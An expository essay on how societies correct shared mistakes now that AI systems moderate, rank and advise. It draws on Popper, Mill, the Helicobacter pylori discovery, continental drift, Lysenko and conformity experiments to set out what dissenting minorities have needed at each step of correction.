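# Keeping a society able to correct its mistakes when AI systems mediate information and decisions

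## How societies correct shared mistakes, and where AI now enters

Collective error correction is the process by which a society finds and abandons a false or harmful belief that most of its members, or most of its experts, share. The first people to reject such a belief are usually few, and most of those around them think they are wrong. A heterodox minority is a small group that rejects a view held by most people or most experts in its field. The term applies whether or not the group is right, because outsiders can find it hard to tell at the time.

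AI systems now affect whether challenges to a shared mistake reach people, because they remove posts, rank feeds, and answer questions that people used to take to a doctor, a librarian or a search engine. A society's ability to notice its mistakes therefore depends partly on how companies and public bodies build, buy and configure these systems.

Accuracy, free speech and diversity of opinion all affect a society's ability to correct its mistakes, but a designer can improve any one of them and leave that ability no better, or make it worse. Accuracy is a matter of how many beliefs are true today. A reference book with 99 correct entries out of 100 that nobody can amend is better for now than a sloppier book that publishes corrections, but it will keep its one error forever. John Stuart Mill defended free speech partly because discussion exposes errors, yet a person can speak freely without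 ever being heard by anyone able to check the claim. Similarly, a population can hold forty rival opinions about diet for a century without testing any of them.

### Popper's fallibilism

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the best-known account of why a society needs to be able to correct its mistakes. He started from the logical point that no number of observations can prove a universal law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. He concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that all knowledge is provisional, a view philosophers call fallibilism. Knowledge grows as people propose a tentative theory to solve a problem, try to eliminate its errors, and then take on the new problems those attempts reveal. The tests are fallible too, because each has to stop at some statement that researchers agree to accept. Popper compared that agreement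 to a jury's verdict, which a court can later quash. People can therefore never safely stop looking for errors, and a society needs working ways to look. Popper applied this idea to politics by describing an open society, in which citizens can criticise policies and the society drops bad ones much as scientists drop refuted theories. His related point about removing bad rulers concerns who has the power to act on a criticism.

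Popper also acknowledged that scientists often keep a theory when much of the evidence conflicts with it, and that they do not give it up until they have a better one. So after an error is exposed, particular people still have to do a good deal of practical work before the belief is abandoned.

### The five steps of correction

Correcting a shared mistake has five steps: someone doubts, says so, reaches a person able to judge, has the claim tested, and sees the result adopted. This working division doesn't come from an established theory, but it helps locate where correction fails.

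In an invented example, beekeepers in one district have always fed their hives sugar syrup in late autumn. Everyone agrees that this gets colonies through the winter, and the beekeepers' association recommends it in its handbook. Ines, who keeps nine hives, runs out of syrup one October and loses fewer colonies than her neighbours. She begins to doubt the practice (step one) and writes about it on the association's forum (step two). Most readers tell her she got lucky, which is possible with only nine hives, but an entomologist at the agricultural college sees the post and thinks it's worth investigating (step three). The college feeds forty hives, leaves another forty unfed, and counts the survivors in March (step four). More of the unfed hives survive, the association rewrites its handbook, and by the next autumn most of the district has stopped buying syrup (step five).

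If the fed hives had done better, the first four steps would have worked just as well. The district would have kept feeding syrup, with better reason than before.

Since each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time once reached, only about 17% of challenges get through all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Halving the success rate at any one step halves that share. Nobody knows the real rates, which surely differ between steps and fields, but a system that handles only one step can still do a lot of damage. The damage is also hard to see, because if the forum loses Ines's post, the college runs no trial and nobody notices that one is missing.

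### Three kinds of AI mediation

AI mediation means that an AI system determines or shapes what information reaches people or what decisions they make, through moderation, ranking or advice.

Moderation is removing, hiding, labelling or limiting the reach of content under a rule. On a large platform, the first check usually comes from a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the score is above a high threshold set by the platform, the software acts alone. In a middle band, it may label the post, reduce its reach or send it to a human reviewer. Below that band, it does nothing. *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) lists labelling, downranking and removal among the remedies proposed for misinformation on social media. All of them act on the second and third steps. If the beekeepers' forum has a rule against harmful advice on animal care,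 a post that urges people to stop feeding bees before winter could well score high. If the post were removed, Ines would at least be able to see that. If its reach is reduced instead, the post stays up, but the entomologist never comes across it, and Ines may conclude that nobody was interested.

Ranking is choosing the order in which people see posts, pages or products, and recommendation is ranking without a search query. The software typically gathers hundreds of candidate items, predicts how likely the user is to click, watch, reply to or buy each one, combines the predictions into one score, and sorts the items by score. Google Discover, a feed on mobile phones, suggests news, older articles and videos based on the user's interests and search history, without being asked. Ranking needs no rule and deletes nothing, so anyone who scrolls far enough can still find the item in four-hundredth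 place. Ranking mainly affects the third step, because it largely determines whether the entomologist sees the post. It also affects the first, because people often begin to doubt when they run into something that does not fit what they believe, and the fifth, because a new result has to reach the people who hold the old belief.

An advisory system is an AI that answers questions, summarises evidence or proposes a decision. Older search engines returned a list of sources, and the reader could see when they disagreed. An advisory system returns a single answer, and the reader can't see what it left out. Its advice can affect the first step, as when Ines asks a chatbot in October whether skipping the syrup is dangerous, gets a firm yes, and drives to the shop. It can affect the fourth, when the college asks for a summary of earlier studies before paying for a trial. And it affects the fifth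 every time a beginner asks how to prepare a hive for winter and gets either the old handbook's answer or the new one's.

These kinds have begun to overlap. Google now places written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many lists of search results, and offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), described people adopting the two as a single search experience, which means that ranking and advice arrive together. Advice is also beginning to merge with action. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. One example is an assistant that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such an assistant could have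 a crate of syrup delivered to Ines before she had considered doing without it.

### How developers train a language model

Chatbots run on language models, and so do many of the newer tools for moderation and ranking. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers cut an enormous collection of text into short pieces, roughly words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the piece that did come next and adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare the result to a market price or a government statistic, which condenses human knowledge into something usable but loses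 detail.

A model at this stage continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers rate the model's outputs. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first so that its answers get higher scores from the second. Raters usually follow written guidelines, so a company's idea of a good answer influences their choices. More recently, developers have also trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and much of the recent improvement in ability comes from this training. A program cannot check whether syrup helps bees in winter, or most of the beliefs that societies have had to correct. Many chatbots also look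 up web pages while they compose an answer, so they can use text newer than their training data.

The first stage of training can work against minority views. Farrell and colleagues point out that a system that matches the probabilities of text tends to be most accurate about situations common in its training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. If nineteen pages in twenty recommend autumn syrup, next-word training pushes the model towards recommending it, just as strongly when the twentieth page is the correct one. Human ratings can then push the model either way, since one rater may reward an answer for mentioning the odd result from the college while another marks it down as confusing.

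### How many people these systems reach

For news, ranking reaches far more people than advice does. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Social media and video networks were for the first time the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). Thirty per cent of respondents called these networks their main source, and 12% used nothing else. The survey covered which platforms people use, not how each platform orders its posts, so the 54% figure is a proxy for exposure to AI ranking. It is probably a fair one, because the largest networks listed are Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok.

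Chatbots are well behind, with 10% of respondents using one for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share ranged from 4% in the United Kingdom to about 14% in South Korea. Only 1% called AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Some 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable, which leaves part of that judgment to the chatbot. In a separate question, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source.

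The numbers are much larger for advice of every kind. OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg reported in July in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Google reports more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode and more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The AI Overviews figure measures exposure but is a poor measure of demand, because the summaries appear whether or not searchers want them. The Reuters Institute found that Google restricts these summaries on searches for the latest news and shows them on background questions, which is where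 a long-standing shared mistake would come up. None of these figures measures how often people ask about something that a minority disputes.

### Two opposed starting positions

One camp expects AI mediators to narrow what anyone can challenge. Wihbey argues that AI systems learn from the human past, while democratic life often depends on knowledge and preferences that people have not yet voiced. He also worries about circularity, since developers try to fit AI to what people believe and value, but if AI has already shaped those beliefs and values, a good fit proves nothing. He fears lock-in, in which a belief becomes so dominant and self-reinforcing that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (2025), a position paper Wihbey co-wrote with He, Qiu and colleagues, attributes the problem partly to how companies develop AI, which can create hidden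 influences on public belief that social dynamics can then amplify, and argues that early intervention could reverse the harm.

The other camp asks what AI is replacing. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". The reasoning is that social media feeds earn money from attention, which outrage holds, while a company that sells expert-level answers loses customers and risks lawsuits when the answers are false. Roper quotes Williams's argument at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to his essay. Someone in this camp could add that a chatbot might help Ines by explaining in a minute why nine hives prove little and how many a fair trial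 would need.

Roper likes the argument but doubts it, because a handful of companies own the models, the training data include the same prejudices that circulate on social media, and Google has tested software that rewrites publishers' headlines, so an intermediary can alter evidence as well as select it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts smaller effects than either camp does. It expects that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will still consume little political news, and that lasting shifts in public opinion will remain hard to bring about. That forecast is about politics and may not apply to questions like how to treat an illness or keep a beehive, where people look for an answer and act on it the same day.

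The two camps disagree mainly about cases in which the experts share society's mistake. Both can accept that an adviser that moves a billion people towards expert opinion makes a society more accurate wherever the experts are right, as they usually are on settled questions. But when the experts are wrong, such an adviser spreads the error faster, unless it also passes challenges to expert opinion on to somebody who can test them.

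## What past minorities needed to correct a majority

A bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum (the stretch of gut just below it). Antibiotics can cure these ulcers, but for most of the twentieth century doctors believed that stomach acid caused them. Two doctors in Perth, Australia, identified the bacterial cause in the early 1980s, when almost every specialist disagreed, and ordinary treatment took more than ten years to change. Both men left detailed accounts, so their claim can be followed through the five steps to see where it got stuck.

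### Ulcers before 1979

The idea that bacteria cause ulcers was an old one. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers under the microscope by 1875, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), but they struggled to identify the right one. In the 1900s a researcher named Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but nobody could reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to cut out the sources of infection. Others could not reproduce his results either, removing every infected site proved dangerous and impossible, and by 1940 researchers had abandoned his theory.

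"No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular saying since 1910, and treatments supported the idea that acid caused ulcers. In the 1940s surgeons learned to cut the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Stress was the other favourite explanation, especially after ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War.

In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found the right kind of organism, spiral bacteria, in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and they warned that the usual laboratory stain did not show it well. Their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach or gut complaints. He cited Freedberg and Barron but used the stain they had warned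 about.

### Warren and Marshall

In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a thin blue line on the surface of a routine sample of inflamed stomach lining. At high magnification he thought he could see bacteria. Warren (2005) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, that his colleagues could not see them until he used a silver stain. They then agreed that the bacteria were there but doubted that they mattered, and challenged him to find more cases. He eventually found them in about a third of the stomach samples he examined.

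Warren could begin to doubt because other people had bought flexible endoscopes for other reasons. Until the 1970s, most stomach tissue reached pathologists from operations or autopsies, and the surface layer decayed before the preservative got to it. The new endoscopes let doctors take small, fresh samples from many living patients.

Warren's claim then stalled at step three. Clinicians told him that everybody knew the stomach was sterile, and that somebody would already have described any bacteria living there. Several people had described them over about a hundred years, but mostly in animals and in publications that stomach specialists did not read. Warren had no patients, so he could not get the samples he needed from undamaged parts of the stomach. He worked alone for two years. In 1981 Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project and disliked the one on offer, came to his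 room and asked to see the slides. Warren calls him the first person to show any interest.

In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren studied 100 consecutive patients. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) describes how the hospital's gastroenterologists supplied the samples and its microbiology department provided staff and materials free of charge. At first nothing grew, because technicians were throwing the culture plates away after 48 hours, as they did with throat swabs. Over the Easter weekend an outbreak elsewhere in the hospital kept them busy, so the plates sat for five days, and colonies appeared. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer.

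The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a summary of these findings for its annual conference. The full paper went to *The Lancet* in January 1984. Its editor, Ian Munro, wanted to print it but could not find reviewers who agreed that it was important. Warren recalls that no reviewer believed them. Martin Skirrow, who had chaired a conference on a related group of bacteria where Marshall spoke, had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results and told the journal, which published the paper unaltered that June. The claim was published because an editor kept seeking a fair review and an outsider found it easier to check the work than to argue about it.

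The sceptics could still reasonably object that the bacteria might simply settle in tissue that something else had damaged. Marshall had failed to infect animals, so he swallowed about a billion of the organisms himself. After five days he became ill, and a sample on day ten showed severe inflammation. But he was only one person, and he didn't develop an ulcer. Much better evidence came from a double-blind trial that began in 1986, in which all patients received ulcer treatment and some also received drugs against the bacterium. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 1988, showed that ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still carried the bacterium and in 21% of those who had got rid of it.

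Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, later told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall called the sceptics the "Acid Mafia". It seems fair to call specialists careful if they waited for the 1988 trial, but not if they declined to look at the slides in 1980.

### Ten more years to change treatment

The fifth step was slow even after the tests had gone well. In February 1994, a panel of independent experts at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium (*Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, 1994). In 1995, about 75% of ulcer patients were still getting mainly acid-suppressing drugs, according to a timeline from the CDC, the US public health agency. *Do primary care physicians underprescribe antibiotics* (2002) found that only 341 of 904 Italian patients with a definite ulcer diagnosis (37.7%)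 received treatment to clear the infection.

Part of the explanation is that doctors learn from different places. *Differences between generalist and specialist physicians regarding Helicobacter pylori* reports a survey of 4,500 American doctors shortly after the 1994 conference. Specialists and family doctors got their information about the bacterium from different sources and disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Only 30% replied, and doctors who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so surveys like this one may make adoption look faster than it was.

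The result spread partly because of a cheap test, which Marshall described to Walker in *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*. The doctor puts a stomach sample into a gel, which turns from yellow to red if the bacterium is present. Before this, a gastroenterologist who suspected an infection depended on the hospital's pathologist and microbiologist, who might not believe in the bacterium or look for it. With the gel, the gastroenterologist could test for it alone in minutes.

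The other was commercial money. Procter & Gamble already sold a stomach medicine containing bismuth, which kills the bacterium, and AstraZeneca sold an acid-reducing drug that worked well alongside an antibiotic. Both companies had a reason to pay for research and publicity. Marshall thinks a discovery with no product to sell would spread more slowly. He had a financial interest in the tests, but his point is plausible because nobody has a reason to advertise an unpatented treatment.

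### Was one bad study to blame?

People usually blame Palmer for the lost decades. An account that Marshall co-wrote describes the field after 1954 as "frozen in ice", and Marshall told Walker, without offering evidence, that somebody in Palmer's laboratory must have cheated. But Palmer's stain is enough to explain his result, since Warren's own colleagues could not see the bacteria without silver. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman used Palmer's story to illustrate his model, covered in a later section, of how scientists who share results too freely can settle on the wrong theory.

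Radomski and colleagues checked whether researchers were still investigating bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers before Palmer published. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953. They obtained 162 papers, searched the full text for words beginning with "bacter" and "spiroch", and read each passage where one appeared. Four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything.

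The search covered only papers in English, and software had assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 results, so it may have missed some relevant work. Citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. He may still have discouraged someone who would otherwise have revived the idea in the 1960s. But it seems wrong to say that a thriving line of research stopped because everyone read one misleading paper.

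If Palmer had been the cause, the failure would lie at step four, where a bad test gave a false answer, and slowing the spread of striking negative results might help prevent a repeat. Radomski and colleagues point out, though, that wide circulation also gives more people the chance to spot a mistake. According to their evidence, the failure came earlier. Researchers reported bacteria in the stomach in 1946, 1953, 1960 and 1966, and each time assumed that the organisms had nothing to do with the disease. The observations were in print, but nobody in a position to pursue them had begun to doubt that assumption.

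### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener correctly proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. He reached step three easily, since geologists in several countries read and debated his book. Most rejected his proposal, partly because he could not say what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak.

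Continental drift got stuck at step four because the best evidence lay on the ocean floor, where nobody could look. Around 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents. This is close to the modern view, but he had no way to test it. After the Second World War, scientists surveyed the sea bed with echo sounders and towed magnetometers that the military had developed to find submarines, and discovered stripes of alternating magnetism in the rock.

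In a 1963 paper in *Nature*, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes. As molten rock cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards, the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had sent the same idea to two journals that year, and both rejected it. Surveys soon found the mirror pattern, and most geologists changed their minds within about five years, more than three decades after Wegener's death in 1930.

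Critics of the claim that a bacterium causes ulcers also asked how anything could live in stomach acid. Marshall worked out only after the 1984 paper that the bacterium surrounds itself with ammonia, which neutralises the acid. People can often establish that something happens well before they know how, so a missing mechanism is a poor reason to refuse to test a claim, even though it is a fair reason to think the claim less likely.

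### Lysenko's genetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected the existence of genes and claimed he could permanently alter crops by changing their growing conditions. Soviet geneticists knew he was wrong, and many said so during the 1930s. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, who died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his report. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and institutes dismissed their geneticists.

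Many people doubted Lysenko's claims, and laboratories abroad had been running good tests for decades. The state had closed step two, and protection reopened it. Physicists, whom the government needed for its weapons programme, sheltered some genetics research in their own institutes, and in 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke openly in the Academy of Sciences against one of Lysenko's allies. Nikita Khrushchev, Lysenko's last patron, fell from power that October. Inspectors then examined the records of Lysenko's experimental farm and found that his successes did not hold up. He lost his institute in 1965.

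Lysenko himself began in a dissenting minority. He came from a peasant family, had little formal training, and attacked a scientific establishment that looked down on him, and newspapers praised him for it. The story of the brave outsider fits him about as well as it fits Marshall. But unlike Marshall, who kept asking people to test his claim, Lysenko used the state to stop them from testing his.

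### The abolition of the slave trade

No experiment could have settled whether Britain should stop buying and selling people, so it is less obvious in what sense abolition corrected a mistake. Still, the movement's history follows the steps fairly well. Some Quakers had condemned slavery since the seventeenth century, with little effect outside their own community. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Quakers could not sit in Parliament, so they found an ally there in William Wilberforce. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789, and in 1792 Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade. The campaign then stalled at step five, because merchants and plantation owners had influence in Parliament and the wars with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous. Parliament ended the trade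 in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

People could check the factual parts of the dispute. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy. Thomas Clarkson, the abolition committee's chief investigator, went through ships' crew lists and showed that sailors died at a far higher rate in the slave trade than in other trades. The rest of the dispute was about whose interests counted, and on that question British readers began to hear from people the earlier debate had left out.

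A moral change has a good claim to be a correction if it survives the removal of false factual beliefs, if the people who bear the costs have had a say, and if it lasts while others remain free to argue against it. Philosophers who think there are moral facts will treat these conditions only as evidence, since they hold that slavery was wrong whatever anybody came to believe. Those who deny such facts may find that correction consists of nothing more than meeting the conditions. On either view, the conditions rule out some changes that were mistaken for progress. Early in the twentieth century, a small group of reformers persuaded many American states and several European countries to sterilise people whom they considered unfit. Many educated people thought this was progress, but it fails the first two conditions because it rested on bad genetics and the people sterilised had no say.

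### Fields that lose a star

The Soviet case is extreme, but people can hold back even when no one threatens them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, measured this in biomedical research. They identified 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, they used PubMed's software to find others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and they counted each resulting cluster as a subfield. A paper on yeast, for example, produced a cluster of 72 related articles.

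They then matched these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others whose leading scientist was of similar age and standing but had not died. Comparing how the two groups changed after the death removes most of the ordinary ups and downs of a research topic. Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%, enough to offset the fall within five years. The rise was largest among papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%, which increased by about 38%, while those in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

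Few of the stars had been in an obvious position to block outsiders. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government grants, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. The effect was stronger where the star was more eminent. It disappeared where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, although that comparison rests on few cases and may reflect other differences between the subfields.

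Azoulay and colleagues show a loss at step two, in the papers that outsiders did not write while the star was alive. Their results are not evidence that the stars were wrong. The newcomers brought in ideas from other fields but did not overturn much, and citations measure attention better than truth. Older studies have also found little sign that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than young ones.

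### Experiments on minorities and allies

Laboratory experiments test only trivial beliefs, but they can isolate the effect of having an ally, which a case history like Warren and Marshall's cannot. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. Asch then put each participant in a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer aloud, and participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer instead, errors fell to roughly a quarter of that level. An actor who gave a different wrong answer from the group also helped a good deal, so part of the benefit came from breaking the unanimity. When the ally joined the majority halfway through, participants' errors went back up.

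In 1969, Serge Moscovici reversed the set-up to test whether a minority can influence a majority. He showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, each made up of four real participants and two actors who called every slide green. About 32% of participants called a slide green at least once, compared with fewer than 1% in groups without actors, according to Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter. But only 8.42% of all answers were green, according to a set of study notes, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, and that share fell to 1.25% when the actors said green only two-thirds of the time.

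Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether people were changing what they saw or only what they said. After each slide, participants looked at a white screen and reported the colour of the afterimage, which differs for blue and green. Their reports shifted after they had heard from a minority, and shifted more once the other person had left the room. Attempts to replicate this gave mixed results, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

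The actors in the blue-slide experiment were wrong, although people often cite it as encouragement for dissenters. Consistency made the actors more persuasive, and would have done so whatever colour the slides were. Asch's finding about an ally is more useful to a society that wants to correct its errors, because the ally mostly helped people report what they could already see.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested something closer to step five in a 2018 experiment published in *Science*. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in pairs, saw a photograph of a face, and earned money if they both typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added actors who always used a different one. Most of the group switched to the new name when the actors made up about a quarter of the group or more. With fewer actors, the group kept the old name.

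The 25% figure doesn't show how large a minority must be in general, because players in this game earned money for matching each other and there was no right answer. Medical habits are partly like that, since a doctor who treats patients the way colleagues do is safer from complaints. But a testable claim can get tested with far less than a quarter of the profession behind it, as happened with Warren and Marshall, who were only two people.

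### Why vindicated rebels are a biased sample

Everyone in these stories who turned out to be right is famous for it. There were surely many more people who challenged the experts and were wrong, but they mostly left no trace. Suppose 1,000 people reject expert opinion, 20 of them are right, and nine in ten refuse to give up, whether they are right or not. People later remember the 18 stubborn challengers who were right and forget the 882 who were wrong. A stubborn challenger's chance of being right is 18 in 900, or 2%, the same as for challengers in general, but stubbornness seems to lead to success because only the 18 are remembered. The next section covers how often real challengers are right.

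People who were right but failed are also missing. John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and treated thousands of patients. The authorities refused to approve his medicine and fined him, a leading American journal rejected his paper, and he died in 1980 without recognition. He had many grateful patients but no controlled trial of his treatment. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility and Greek Tragedy* discusses his case. Marshall also told Walker about an Oxford researcher who had seen the bacteria, failed to get a fellowship to study them, and moved on.

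We can use these cases to study what stops a claim from being tested, but not to learn how to recognise a person who is right. They include similar claims that met different conditions, so we can compare them. Freedberg and Barron saw spiral bacteria in 1940, as Warren did in 1979, but only Warren had fresh samples from many patients and a colleague who ran a clinic. Morley and the Cambridge pair had the same idea in the same year but dealt with different editors. Lykoudis and Marshall gave similar drugs for the same disease, but only Marshall had the backing of a hospital that could run a trial. Marshall believes that somebody in England would have found the bacterium within about five years if he and Warren had not. If he is right, the endoscope and the searchable medical index mattered more than anyone's courage.

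### The requirements

| What the minority needed | Step it serves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A way to come across something that does not fit: a new instrument, or a search that reaches old and foreign work | Doubts | Endoscopes and ship magnetometers; case histories only |
| Protection from punishment | Says so | Lysenko; Azoulay and colleagues suggest that reputation alone can deter people |
| At least one ally | Says so, and reaches a person able to judge | Asch's experiments, for simple judgements; Marshall and Wilberforce |
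| An outlet that will carry a claim most reviewers reject | Reaches a person able to judge | *The Lancet* in 1984; Morley's two rejections |
| Someone outside the dispute with the money and equipment to check | Has the claim tested | Skirrow's laboratory; the free help at Royal Perth Hospital |
| A cheap test that ordinary practitioners can run themselves | Has the claim tested, and sees the result adopted | The gel test for ulcers |
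| A trusted body to endorse the result, and somebody with a reason to spread it | Sees the result adopted | The 1994 conference and the drug companies; even with both, adoption took years |

The people who help a minority do not have to believe its claim. Munro could keep looking for a reviewer without accepting that bacteria cause ulcers, and Skirrow only had to be curious enough to run the cultures. Most of the items on the list would help a mistaken minority as much as a correct one. Lysenko had allies, outlets, money and official endorsement, but his claims could not have survived an independent test. A system that gives dissenters everything on the list except independent testing will spread errors along with corrections.

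## How much dissent to let through when most of it is wrong

Anyone who sets up a moderation rule, a feed or a chatbot has to decide how much dissent to let through. The best-known argument for letting almost everything through is in the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's argument

Mill argues that silencing an unpopular opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or completely false. If it is true, society loses the chance to replace an error with the truth, and nobody can rule out that it is true without assuming their own infallibility. Mill thought unpopular opinions were most often partly true. If the opinion is completely false, people who hold the true one lose the practice of defending it and end up with a "dead dogma".

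Mill's argument rests mostly on the claim about infallibility, and he raised the obvious objection to it himself: governments collect taxes and fight wars on the strength of beliefs that may be wrong, so they should be allowed to suppress opinions on the same terms. He answered that relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt at refutation is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent such attempts. This is a good argument against a ban that stops people from testing a claim, but a weaker one against a platform that shows a medical rumour to fewer people and passes it to a drug-safety office, because the official view can still be refuted. Mill's premise supports giving every claim a way to be tested, which is much less than giving every claim a large audience.

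He also answered officials who call an opinion harmful without addressing whether it is true. Whether an opinion does harm is itself a matter of opinion, so people need to be free to dispute that too. They also need to be free to dispute a modern rule against harmful content, because the people who wrote it may have overestimated the harm.

*On Liberty* uses Rousseau as an example of partial truth. Mill thought educated opinion in the eighteenth century was nearer the truth than Rousseau was, but that Rousseau supplied things it had neglected, such as the value of a simple life. The premise that a mistaken view may contain part of the truth works well for politics, ethics and broad theories. Wegener, for example, was right that the continents moved, though he was wrong about the cause. The premise works less well for a narrow factual claim, such as that the measles vaccine causes autism,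 where a partial truth is harder to find.

Mill's argument that unchallenged beliefs become dead dogma is the easiest to satisfy without spreading more dissent. He wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, except in mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. But he also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he hoped teachers would find a substitute for real opponents. If a good teacher can present the objections to a class, students can learn the reasons for a true belief without anyone sending false claims to ten million people.

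Mill thought that truth can lose. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought people were often as keen on error as on truth, and he admitted that free discussion can make partisans worse. He thought the benefit went to calmer bystanders who hear both sides. His case for open discussion therefore depends on having bystanders who are able to judge, which is the third step of correction.

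### How often dissenters are right

The main objection to letting all dissent through starts from the base rate, the share of dissenting claims that turn out to be right. Nobody has measured this for claims that reject settled expert opinion, and the nearest figures come from professional research. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues used betting markets among researchers to estimate that a typical hypothesis in a set of psychology studies had about a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Trained people chose these hypotheses and drugs, and someone paid to test them, so the base rate for all challenges to experts, including anonymous posts, is probably a good deal lower.

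The false claims also do damage while people sort them out, as *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* (Nash, 2018) explains. Someone deciding whether to support a smoking ban at work will base the decision partly on how likely it seems that second-hand smoke causes cancer. Most people cannot assess that themselves, so they rely on what experts tell them and on how much the experts seem to agree. Dissent that makes experts look more divided than they are therefore changes what people support, even among people who know that scientists never agree unanimously. In one of Nash's examples, an Australian newspaper reported on its front page in 2013 that a new study had found no link between rising seas and global warming. One of the study's authors said the link was in the study. The newspaper withdrew the online story and printed a correction, but corrections often fail to undo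 a belief.

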